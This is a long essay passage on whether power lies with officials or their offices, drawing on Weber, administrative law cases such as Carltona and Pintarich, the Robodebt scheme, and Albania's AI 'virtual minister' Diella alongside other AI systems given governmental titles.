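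In a later study, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed their target with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. A permit clerk can choose how strictly to apply the rules, but an autocrat who stays alive can affect the office itself by preventing elections.

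### Discretion and inside knowledge

Constraints may explain why an individual president matters less than an individual dictator, but disability examiners work under thick manuals and still reach different decisions. Michael Lipsky gave the classic explanation in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that the policy people receive consists largely of these workers' decisions and routines. For example, even if a legislature votes for equal treatment, how a family is treated depends on what the caseworker does on the day they visit.

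Lipsky thought that such workers keep their discretion because their superiors need them to have it. No manual can list every kind of domestic quarrel that a police officer might walk into, and rules detailed enough to come close would take too long to read. The work also happens out of the supervisor's sight, and there is never enough time for it. A caseworker with twice as many clients as she can serve has to ration her attention, so she develops habits such as making people wait, sorting them into rough types, or favouring those who are likely to succeed. She can do all of this without disobeying anyone. Agencies have since moved some of these decisions from caseworkers to software.

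On this account, personal variation looks less like rebellion than the word "discretion" suggests. A disability examiner may be strict because she reads "unable to work" more narrowly than a colleague who trained in another office, or because she has learned to distrust a certain kind of medical letter, without any wish to keep people off benefits. It would be odd to describe the difference between her decisions and his as her will prevailing over the applicant's resistance.

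Motives do matter sometimes. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of American federal employees to voter registrations. They followed procurement officers who stayed in the same post while the presidency changed party, and who might now be working for a president whose politics they disliked. Cost overruns on the contracts of officers in this position were about 8% larger than average. Spenkuch and his colleagues thought low morale a better explanation than sabotage. They also found that political appointees came and went with each president, while civil servants did not.

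As his stories of Frederick the Great and the tsars suggest, Weber believed that trained officials usually prevail over the politicians above them. Writing about Germany's parliament in 1918, he divided officials' knowledge into technical knowledge, which comes from training, and official knowledge, which comes from access to the administration's files and reports. He thought officials turned official knowledge into a source of power by classifying it as secret, and he wanted parliamentary committees to have the right to demand documents and question officials under oath.

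When Ruth retired, her successor Dana inherited her files but not her understanding of flood risk. An official who dominates a minister through secret files therefore owes much of that advantage to the post. If the advantage comes from thirty years of experience, the official could still exert some of that influence as an outside consultant.

Weber's claim is too sweeping. A few anecdotes about kings cannot show whether rulers or their officials usually win, and Weber admitted that businessmen often know their own affairs better than the officials who regulate them. The American procurement officers also show how an official can frustrate a government's aims without getting her own way, since a higher cost overrun hurts the president without obviously benefiting the official.

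Better evidence supports the more modest claim that an administration loses something when its people leave. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. The winners brought in new staff across the municipal services, including the schools. Pupils' test scores in those schools were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The new staff did not do quite as well, at least at first, but the loss was small and the schools stayed open, so Weber was roughly right that a bureaucracy keeps running when its staff are replaced.

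### A false captain and a strict examiner

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a second-hand Prussian captain's uniform and took command of some soldiers he met in the street in Berlin. Although he had no papers and was a stranger to everyone involved, the soldiers followed him by train to the town of Köpenick, where he arrested the mayor and took several thousand marks from the treasury.

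On Weber's definition, Voigt had power that afternoon because he carried out his own will against the mayor's resistance. That power could not have belonged to his captaincy, because he had none, and the arrest had no legal force. The soldiers obeyed because they believed that one obeys captains and mistook him for one. Hofling's nurses likewise took orders from a doctor who did not exist. Experiments in which people obey a title therefore show that beliefs about offices affect behaviour, sometimes very strongly, but the results would be the same if offices had no power and people merely thought they did.

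Voigt's case does not support the view that power belongs to the holder's own person either. The police had recently expelled him from Berlin as an undesirable. Few other shoemakers would have had the nerve to impersonate an officer, but even he could not have commanded one soldier in his ordinary clothes.

The differences found in studies of real officials do not show that the power belongs to the individual. A strict examiner refuses people whom a lenient one would accept, but both examiners' decisions bind the applicant because the law assigns the decision to whoever has the job. The variation between examiners measures how differently people use a power, and it would look the same whether the power belonged to them, to the post or to the agency.

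A defender of the holder view can reasonably reply that Weber's definition of power requires a will, and an examiner's will can only make a difference where she has a choice. The outcome depends on her for the 23% of applicants on the margin, but almost any examiner would have reached the same result for the other 77%, so it is hard to attribute those results to her will. On this reading, an official's power is partly her own, and her share grows with her discretion. The Italian managers strengthen the reply, because they kept part of their influence when they moved.

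The reply is right about influence, but it doesn't apply to the power to decide, which an examiner loses on retirement, just as Ruth did. Even the managers' talent could raise an office's output only once they were running it, and each time they moved, the agency first had to give them another office to run.

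## Can an office act when no human makes the decision?

Suppose the city buys software that checks building plans against the code and emails out permits in Dana's name while she sleeps. Whether Dana was strict or lenient would no longer matter, because nobody would decide the individual cases. A builder would still want to know whether his permit was valid and whose decision it was. Part of this problem is older than computers, since the official named in a law has often never seen the file.

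### The minister who never saw the file

In 1942 the British government requisitioned a London food factory owned by a company called Carltona. Wartime regulations gave this power to the Commissioners of Works, a body that never met and whose functions fell to the minister of works. A civil servant in the ministry had made the decision and signed the requisition letter. Carltona objected that the people the law authorized to decide had never considered the matter.

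The Court of Appeal ruled for the government in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene observed that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all personally, so responsible officials normally carry them out. He held that, constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it, and would also have to answer to Parliament for giving an important matter to an official too junior to handle it.

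The court needed a rule like this because English law generally forbids anyone who receives a power from Parliament to pass it on without permission. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that under the Carltona principle the official acts as the minister's "alter ego". The minister therefore delegates nothing, and the usual limits on delegation do not apply. Those limits were never very strict. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, traces them to the needs of British administration in the 1940s and argues that they have developed into a doctrine that permits a great deal of delegation.

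Parliament can still require a particular person to decide. In 1973 the government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, under an order that a junior minister had signed. Parpworth (2020) explains in *Held to account* that the Supreme Court had to decide whether the secretary of state should have considered the case personally. The court held in 2020 that he should have. Adams's detention had therefore been unlawful, and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape from it.

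It is hard to treat a computer program as a minister's alter ego under the Carltona principle, because the principle assumes that a responsible official considered the case in the minister's place, and under full automation nobody does. Lord Greene's practical argument for the principle still applies well to software, since a department that pays millions of people cannot show each case to its minister. A minister could also answer to Parliament for buying a bad program.

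In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sales (2025) warned government lawyers not to assume that the principle extends to automated systems. He thought a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way at all. The question matters less when an official uses software as an aid and makes the decision herself. Sales suggested that where Parliament has given someone a discretion, it may be unlawful to run a system that person does not oversee, because she has to be willing to consider unusual cases. The lecture does not bind any court, and the law remains unsettled. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, has begun to examine whether new legislation is needed.

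### A letter that nobody checked

An Australian court came closer to this question in a dispute over a letter from the tax office. A taxpayer named Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax in one sum while the office considered the interest. He then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer generated a letter in a deputy commissioner's name, accepting $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest.

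Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer argued before the Federal Court of Australia that a letter from the tax office had cancelled the interest he owed. All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that his payment would settle everything, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody with authority had reached any conclusion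 about the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would take the result for a decision. Anyone could ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but Celantano was doing his job. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without noticing the typist's mistake. If officials could disown such letters by explaining what they had really been thinking, neither taxpayers nor their banks could rely on them. He added that the expectation of human thought behind a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

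Kerr's argument about reliance was stronger than the majority's. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such mix-ups to be rare, which was optimistic given how many letters a tax office sends. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority's two-part test came from an earlier immigration case. That case concerned when a decision became final, and nobody doubted that a human had made it. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

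The ruling in *Pintarich* is narrower than a rule that computers can never make official decisions, because a human official was dealing with the request and the computer misreported his position. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal question. The ruling leaves parliaments free to remove the requirement for a mental process, as Kerr noted Australia's had already done for the registration of business names.

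### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

A deeming provision is a legal rule that treats one thing as if it were another. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 contains one (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). It lets the secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, arrange for computer programs under the secretary's control to make decisions, and it treats each of those decisions as the secretary's own. If the city council adopted the same rule for building permits, the overnight permits would be Dana's decisions, even though she had not thought about any of them.

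Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, report that by 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer. They criticise Parliament for adding these one at a time, often without any safeguards.

Under section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a decision that belongs to the secretary of state may be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This extends the Carltona principle to machines in social security. In British tax law, a tribunal held in 2017 that a computer could not impose a penalty that the law left to a tax officer. In 2020 Parliament provided retrospectively that the tax authority could use computers for its officers' functions.

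In German law, the kind of decision matters more. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An official has discretion if she *may* grant an exemption when certain conditions are met. She has a margin of assessment if she must make a judgement that the courts will not fully re-examine, such as how well a candidate did in an oral examination. Under a rule like this, Dana's software could refuse a house because the plot was too small, but it could not decide whether to make an exception.

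Under a separate rule, German tax offices may process a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a box on the form, which gives them an easy way to get a human decision. Section 35a is part of an ordinary statute, so the federal parliament can weaken its protection by allowing more automation in another one.

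Australia has recently moved the other way. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for the support of more than 770,000 people, and Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) reports about 660,000 claims a day. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to pay or reject claims and to approve some support plans. The minister could later add other kinds of decision.

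Brennan and her colleagues had a more basic objection. The bill, as introduced in May 2026, expressly covered decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. As far as they knew, no Australian law had done this before. Many statutes allow an official to act only if she is "satisfied" of something. A deeming rule for such a decision has to treat the official as satisfied when nobody has considered the case, so the law supplies the mental process that was missing in *Pintarich*. NDIS (2026) confirmed in August that Parliament had passed the new laws. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

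A general Australian law on automated decisions is still a proposal. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that September that would generally prevent discretionary judgements from being automated, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

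People also need to know that a program made the decision before they can challenge it on that ground. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports. A duty to describe such decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

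### When the software invents the rule

Section 6A was written for software that follows rules somebody wrote. Generative AI, which composes text, can cite rules that do not exist. Israel's Supreme Court ruled on such a case in March 2026, and Afik Law's *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) gives the ruling in English. The city had based a decision on an official circular that an AI tool had invented, complete with section numbers and detailed quotations.

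The court's vice president, Noam Sohlberg, treated the city's failure as arbitrariness and required public authorities to check an AI system's output before deciding. Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz agreed, but thought that in some cases the problem might affect whether the authority had the power to act at all. Israeli law forbids an authority to delegate its discretion without explicit permission. Officials who use AI as they would a calculator or a drafting tool keep their discretion, but if they let it make the decision, they may have delegated that discretion.

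She also doubted that a human reviewer at the end of the process is enough, because people tend to defer to automated systems. A reviewer must understand the system's weaknesses and have the authority to reject its recommendations. Kanfi-Steinitz pointed out that the man who challenged the city might never have discovered the error if its decision had not cited the imaginary circular in such detail.

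Courts have made similar mistakes. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals in the United States cancelled an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because it relied on cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, apparently with AI, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeal court treated it as a real order that had to be set aside, much as Kerr thought the law should handle official mistakes. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court found that a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs had not breached due process, because he had reached his decision before consulting it.

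In all three countries, a human official put their name to the result. The rulings therefore concern how much attention an official must give a decision, and leave open what would happen if an AI system issued decisions that no official had seen.

### From the counter to the code

Even when nobody decides an individual case, someone may have decided all such cases in advance. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, developed this idea in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They looked at student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands.

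Officials once assessed students' applications one by one, with some room for judgement, like the front-line workers Michael Lipsky studied. Later, fixed fields and decision trees on a screen guided them, in what Bovens and Zouridis called a screen-level bureaucracy. Eventually computers made most of the decisions, using data from other agencies. For speeding fines, a camera recorded the car's number plate, and a computer found the owner and issued the fine. In such a system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

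On this account, discretion moves from front-line officials to the people who turn statutes into software. Suppose a grant is larger for students who live away from their parents. A programmer has to specify whether a student in a separate flat above the family shop lives "away", and that choice settles the matter for everyone in that position. A caseworker's odd reading of the rule affects only her own clients, and an appeal can correct it. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were in effect making rules without the democratic and legal checks that apply to official rule-makers.

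Later research complicates this account. Aurélien Buffat concluded in a 2015 review that computers sometimes limit front-line officials' discretion and sometimes give them better information for using it, depending on the work. In a 2018 study of the Dutch civil registry, Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak showed how agencies that share data can exclude a citizen from services because of an address entry in a register none of them controls, an outcome no single designer chose. Machine learning weakens the account further because its designers choose the data and the goal but do not write the rule. As Sales pointed out, such a system can give answers its programmers did not foresee.

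Australia's aged care system shows that front-line staff can keep their jobs but lose the power to decide. Human assessors visit older people and collect information about their needs, but a program sets the level of funding. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened received a lower classification, and that the assessors could not override it. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported.

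### Robodebt

The best-known failure of an automated office was also Australian, and its calculation was simple enough to do by hand. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a scheme the public called Robodebt to recover money from people who had received welfare payments.

These payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers usually covered a whole year. The scheme compared those figures with the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency. If the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain, often several years later. If she did not reply or could not find her old payslips, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered and recalculated her benefits from the average.

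Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, lost her job, and then lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no earnings while unemployed. Her employer reported paying her $26,000 for the year. The system would average this over 26 fortnights and count $1,000 as earnings in each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an invented rule, but a realistic one), she would appear to have been overpaid by $450 each time. She would get a demand for $5,850 although she owed nothing.

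Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year. But people who claim benefits for part of a year are likely to have had irregular earnings, so the method was least accurate for the people the agency applied it to. Staff had investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year before the scheme, and at its height the agency was starting about that many investigations every week.

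The government conceded in a 2019 court case brought by Deanna Amato that it could not establish a debt in this way. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. University of Technology Sydney (2026) puts the number of people affected at half a million and the cost of putting things right at about $2 billion.

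In law, the powers to decide that these people owed money belonged mainly to the secretary of the Department of Social Services. A separate Department of Human Services, with its own secretary, ran the payments and exercised many of those powers as a delegate. Under section 6A, a program's decision could count as the secretary's, but the section did not give the secretary the power to find a debt without evidence of one. The demands would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had calculated them by hand, and staff had sometimes averaged people's income that way before the scheme began. Automation let the government make the same error hundreds of thousands of times, with fewer people in a position to notice it.

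Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission into the scheme. In her July 2023 report, she called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told the commission about their sons, who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Much of the report is about what particular officeholders knew. Lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year left this out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, then the secretary of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove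 a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using the method on everybody else.

The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with the power to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 officials, including Campbell and a later secretary of Human Services, had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Neither secretary faced a penalty under the code because both had already left the public service. The rules made it much easier to identify the responsible offices than to penalise the people who had held them.

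### Permits from an empty office

The law can therefore let an office exercise its power without a human deciding the individual case, while still naming a person or public body as the holder of that power. This is a smaller step than making the program itself the official, as Albania's government said it had done with a "virtual minister" in 2025. Courts and agencies already treat results that nobody intended as binding, though some theorists would deny that such results can be public acts.

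If the city adopted a deeming rule, Dana would keep all her legal power over permits, but her practical power would depend on whether she could change the program's settings or overrule it. If she could do either, she might control more building than Ruth ever had. Otherwise, the designer who wrote the test for plot size would have more influence than she did over what people built, without any legal power to issue a permit.

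The council that passed the rule, the department head who bought the software and the official who switched it on all made decisions, and Robodebt shows why that matters for blame. But they decided how to treat a whole class of applications, and nobody considered the individual builder's plans and found them inadequate.

One argument for the view that an office's power is only its holder's was that no permits are issued while the clerk's post is vacant. But suppose Dana resigns, the city again takes three weeks to find a successor, and the program keeps sending out permits every night. Their validity would depend on how the council worded its rule, but the rule could let the arrangement continue during a vacancy, just as many delegations outlast the officials who made them. The office would then be exercising its power without a holder. If a permit turned out to be wrong, a neighbour could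 still sue the city, and the next clerk would have to deal with the error when she started.

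## Has an AI system been appointed to an office?

In the permit example, the program held no office. It worked in the name of an office that Dana held and that was vacant for three weeks. In September 2025, Albania's government presented a program called Diella ("sun") as a member of the cabinet, and news outlets around the world reported that a machine had become a minister. The legal documents gave the program a title but made the prime minister responsible for it.

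### The two decrees

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, won a fourth term in May. When he introduced his new cabinet on 11 September, he announced that Diella would oversee all public procurement, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Albanian tenders had a reputation for corruption, and Rama promised that they would now be "100 per cent free" of it, according to CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025). Before the appointment, Diella was a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the site, developed Diella with Microsoft.

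President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by decree no. 331 of 12 September. Its second article made Rama responsible "for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'" (translation printed in the Manila Bulletin, 2025). Begaj appointed the rest of the cabinet by decree no. 333 of 15 September, which restated that responsibility. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* pointed out that Diella was not on the decree's list of ministers. The Albanian Government's page about the new cabinet mentions the virtual ministry in Rama's entry and describes the new ministers swearing an oath with a hand on the Constitution.

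Both decrees therefore made a man responsible for the program and gave the program itself no power, duty or term of office. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the Constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post. Gazmend Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's MPs, said, "Prime minister's buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts of the Albanian state."

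The decrees also fail the old American test for an office, which is whether the duties continue when the person changes. They name a particular system and list no duties that a replacement would take over. Carpenter remarks that offices place power in common nouns, but "Diella" is a proper noun.

### In the prime minister's speaking time

Diella "addressed" parliament on 18 September, during the debate on the new government's programme. Rama told the chamber beforehand that Diella could speak only during his own speaking time, because the decree had placed it among his responsibilities. He then asked the staff to give it the floor, as Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports. By his account, then, Diella had no right to address parliament except through him.

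In the speech, the avatar, depicted as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, said it had been hurtful to be called unconstitutional for not being human. It said that ministers should be judged by their duties, responsibility and transparency, and that the real danger to constitutions came from inhumane decisions by people in power. Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes, according to Fortune (2025). They boycotted the vote, but the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

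The speech cited 36,000 digitally stamped documents as evidence of Diella's service, but these came from its earlier use on the e-Albania website and had nothing to do with tenders. What it does in procurement is much less clear. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca (2025), in *Experimenting with algorithmic governance*, complained that nobody could tell how far humans supervised the system or which criteria it applied. A year after the announcement, Albania's Constitutional Court described it as an instrument for processing data in procurement procedures. That could mean anything from checking that a bidder has attached the right certificate to ranking all the bids, and only the ranking would come close to deciding who gets the money. Nothing in the court's reasons, as the press reported them, suggests that Diella has ever chosen a winner.

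The government also announced plans for 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, the same number as the seats Rama's party had won. It described Diella as "pregnant" with 83 "children".

In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the National Agency for Information Society were put under house arrest because Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders. The arrests do not prove the allegations, which concerned people at the agency rather than anything Diella had produced. The allegations still show what was wrong with Rama's promise, because even if a program cannot take a bribe, a bidder could bribe the people who write the tender specifications, choose the data and maintain the software.

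The avatar's face belongs to the actor Anila Bisha, who had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant. She sued the government, saying she had never agreed to become a political figure, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026). Her lawyers needed a defendant who could be sued and chose the government, which called the lawsuit unfounded. Bisha complained that people now called her Diella and treated her as "just another minister".

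### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. Its 39 members of parliament argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that no law provided for. They said this upset the separation of powers and bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* had similarly interpreted the decrees as creating a virtual ministry.

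On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The judges noted that this was their first case about AI. They began with the principle that the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers under the Constitution and the law, or who is responsible and accountable for them. They added that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. The court derived this from the rule of law.

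It did not test the decrees against that principle. It considered three kinds of case that the Constitution allows it to hear and found that this case fit none of them.

The court can review "normative" acts, meaning general rules such as the city's building code. The letter appointing Dana as permit clerk would not qualify, because it concerns only her. The judges put the decrees in the same class as the letter. The disputed wording could have a legal effect on the prime minister as an individual, but it did not by itself create new powers or structures.

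The court can also settle disputes between branches of government over who holds a power. The judges accepted that such a dispute might exist here even if the bodies involved denied it. But whoever brings such a case must be a party to the conflict or directly harmed by it, and the 39 members were neither. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees had infringed.

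Finally, the court can examine whether someone was eligible for a constitutional post, including that of minister. In Diella's case, the judges found that there was no constitutional officeholder whose eligibility they could check, regardless of the decrees' wording.

The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the court called the virtual minister an AI program that is not a natural person and has no legal capacity or rights of its own. The rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it. It was not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, some control over property and legal responsibility for what it does.

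The opposition lost the case without the court finding that the decrees were constitutional. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes. However, the court agreed more with Bardhi than with Rama about what Diella is, because it could refuse to examine Diella's eligibility only if Diella was not a minister. The judges could have rejected the request without the broader principle about technological tools, but later courts might treat that principle as a statement of intent.

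Oddly, under this reasoning the decrees escaped review because they achieved so little. A president can call a program a minister as long as the title carries no power. If Begaj had decreed that Diella could award every state contract worth less than a million euros, the decree would have been a general rule creating a new power. The court could then have reviewed it and, on its own principle, would probably have struck it down.

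Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional. There is a good practical case for annulment, because an official decree can mislead people even if it confers no power, and this one did. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca, academics who study politics and the media, wrote that Diella had been officially appointed minister. Strangers in the street apparently took Bisha for a member of the government.

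That confusion bears on the view that offices exist because people accept them. Many people seem to have accepted Diella as a minister, at least in the passive way most people accept most officials. Their acceptance did not make it one, because the legal system had its own test for who is a minister and Diella did not meet it. For the same reason, the building department could not give its clerk the power to ban flat roofs by believing for ten years that the clerk had it.

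The ruling does not settle what would happen if a company lost a tender because of an assessment by Diella that no official had checked. The company would presumably sue the public body that ran the tender, and a court would have to decide, as in *Pintarich*, whether that body had made a decision at all. The judges also did not need to decide whether Albania could make a program a real minister by amending the Constitution. An amendment would take 93 votes in parliament, ten more than Rama's party won.

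The legal effect that the court did find is personal. The court treated the decrees as addressed to the prime minister then being appointed, which suggests that Rama's responsibility for Diella would not pass automatically to his successor, who might need a new decree or might not ask for one.

### A cabinet adviser, a director and an arbitrator

Two earlier attempts to put AI systems into politics were closer to performance art than to government. In 2017 a Russian YouTuber organised a petition to get Alisa, a virtual assistant from the technology company Yandex, onto the presidential ballot, though AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* found no sign that he ever tried to submit the candidacy. A Danish artists' collective founded a party with a chatbot as its leader. Three more recent cases involve institutions with real power.

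In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its stated tasks were to analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and to give technical advice. He did not say it would have a vote. The role he described is similar to that of a cabinet research department, except that the system would work faster and be called a member.

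Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds the state's stakes in its oil, uranium and railway companies. In October 2025 the fund announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with the right to vote. This goes further than anything in the Albanian decrees, because a vote is a legal power. But Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies required directors to be natural persons. Unless a special rule exempted the fund, SKAI was not legally a director, and opponents of a resolution that passed by its single vote would have had an obvious ground for challenging it. This would seldom happen, because on a board with eight human directors, a ninth vote decides the outcome only when the eight are split evenly.

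The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The system reads the submissions, assesses the arguments and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. American courts enforce awards against parties who refuse to pay and set them aside only on narrow grounds, so the draft matters a great deal to a builder who is owed money.

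The parties to a dispute choose an arbitrator for that dispute alone, and the job ends with the award, so the role is not quite an office like the other examples. It resembles the work of the surgeon in *Germaine*, who examined pension applicants on request. But an arbitrator's decision binds people, as a permit clerk's does, so arbitration is a fair test of whether a program can have an official's kind of power.

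The table below compares the four systems. Where an announcement does not specify who can remove a system or who answers for it, the table lists the people who would ordinarily have that role.

| System | Title given | Legal power conferred | Who can override or remove it | Who answers for its acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Virtual minister | None | The prime minister | The prime minister |
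| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet | None announced | The cabinet | The ministers who act on its advice |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voting member of the fund's board | A vote, according to the fund, but doubtful in company law | The government, as the fund's owner | The human directors |
| AI arbitrator, United States | AI arbitrator | None of its own, since an award needs a human signature | The human arbitrator, or either party by not agreeing to use it | The human arbitrator |

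None of these systems clearly holds an office in law. SKAI has the best claim, but that claim depends on a vote that company law may not recognise. The titles are also a poor guide to the systems' importance. Diella has the grandest of the four titles, "Minister", but the least visible effect on any decision.

### Influence without a post

A system can lack legal power and still affect what officials do, much as the tsars' bureaucrats affected the tsars. The Emirati system could do this because it can supply the analysis that ministers see before they decide. If it analyses a hundred proposals and ministers drop the ten it rates worst, it may have influenced policy, even though each minister was free to ignore it. But the ministers might have dropped the same ten anyway. To find out, someone would have to record their views before they saw the analysis, which cabinets do not usually do.

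It is unclear whether this counts as power on Weber's definition, because the system may not have a will to carry out, though the people who choose its data and instructions do. A state company that wanted a favourable report could try to influence the engineers, just as an Albanian bidder might.

The evidence would be easier to collect in arbitration, because there is a draft to compare with the final award. If the human arbitrators changed the result in 30 of every 100 cases, the system would be a useful assistant that often needed correcting. If they changed only one, the drafts could be excellent, or the arbitrators could have stopped reading them carefully, as Justice Kanfi-Steinitz feared human reviewers might. One way to tell would be to slip in some drafts with deliberate errors and count how many the arbitrators caught. If they missed most of them, the system would in practice be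 settling most of the disputes, even though the awards would still carry a person's name.

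## Must an officeholder be a human being?

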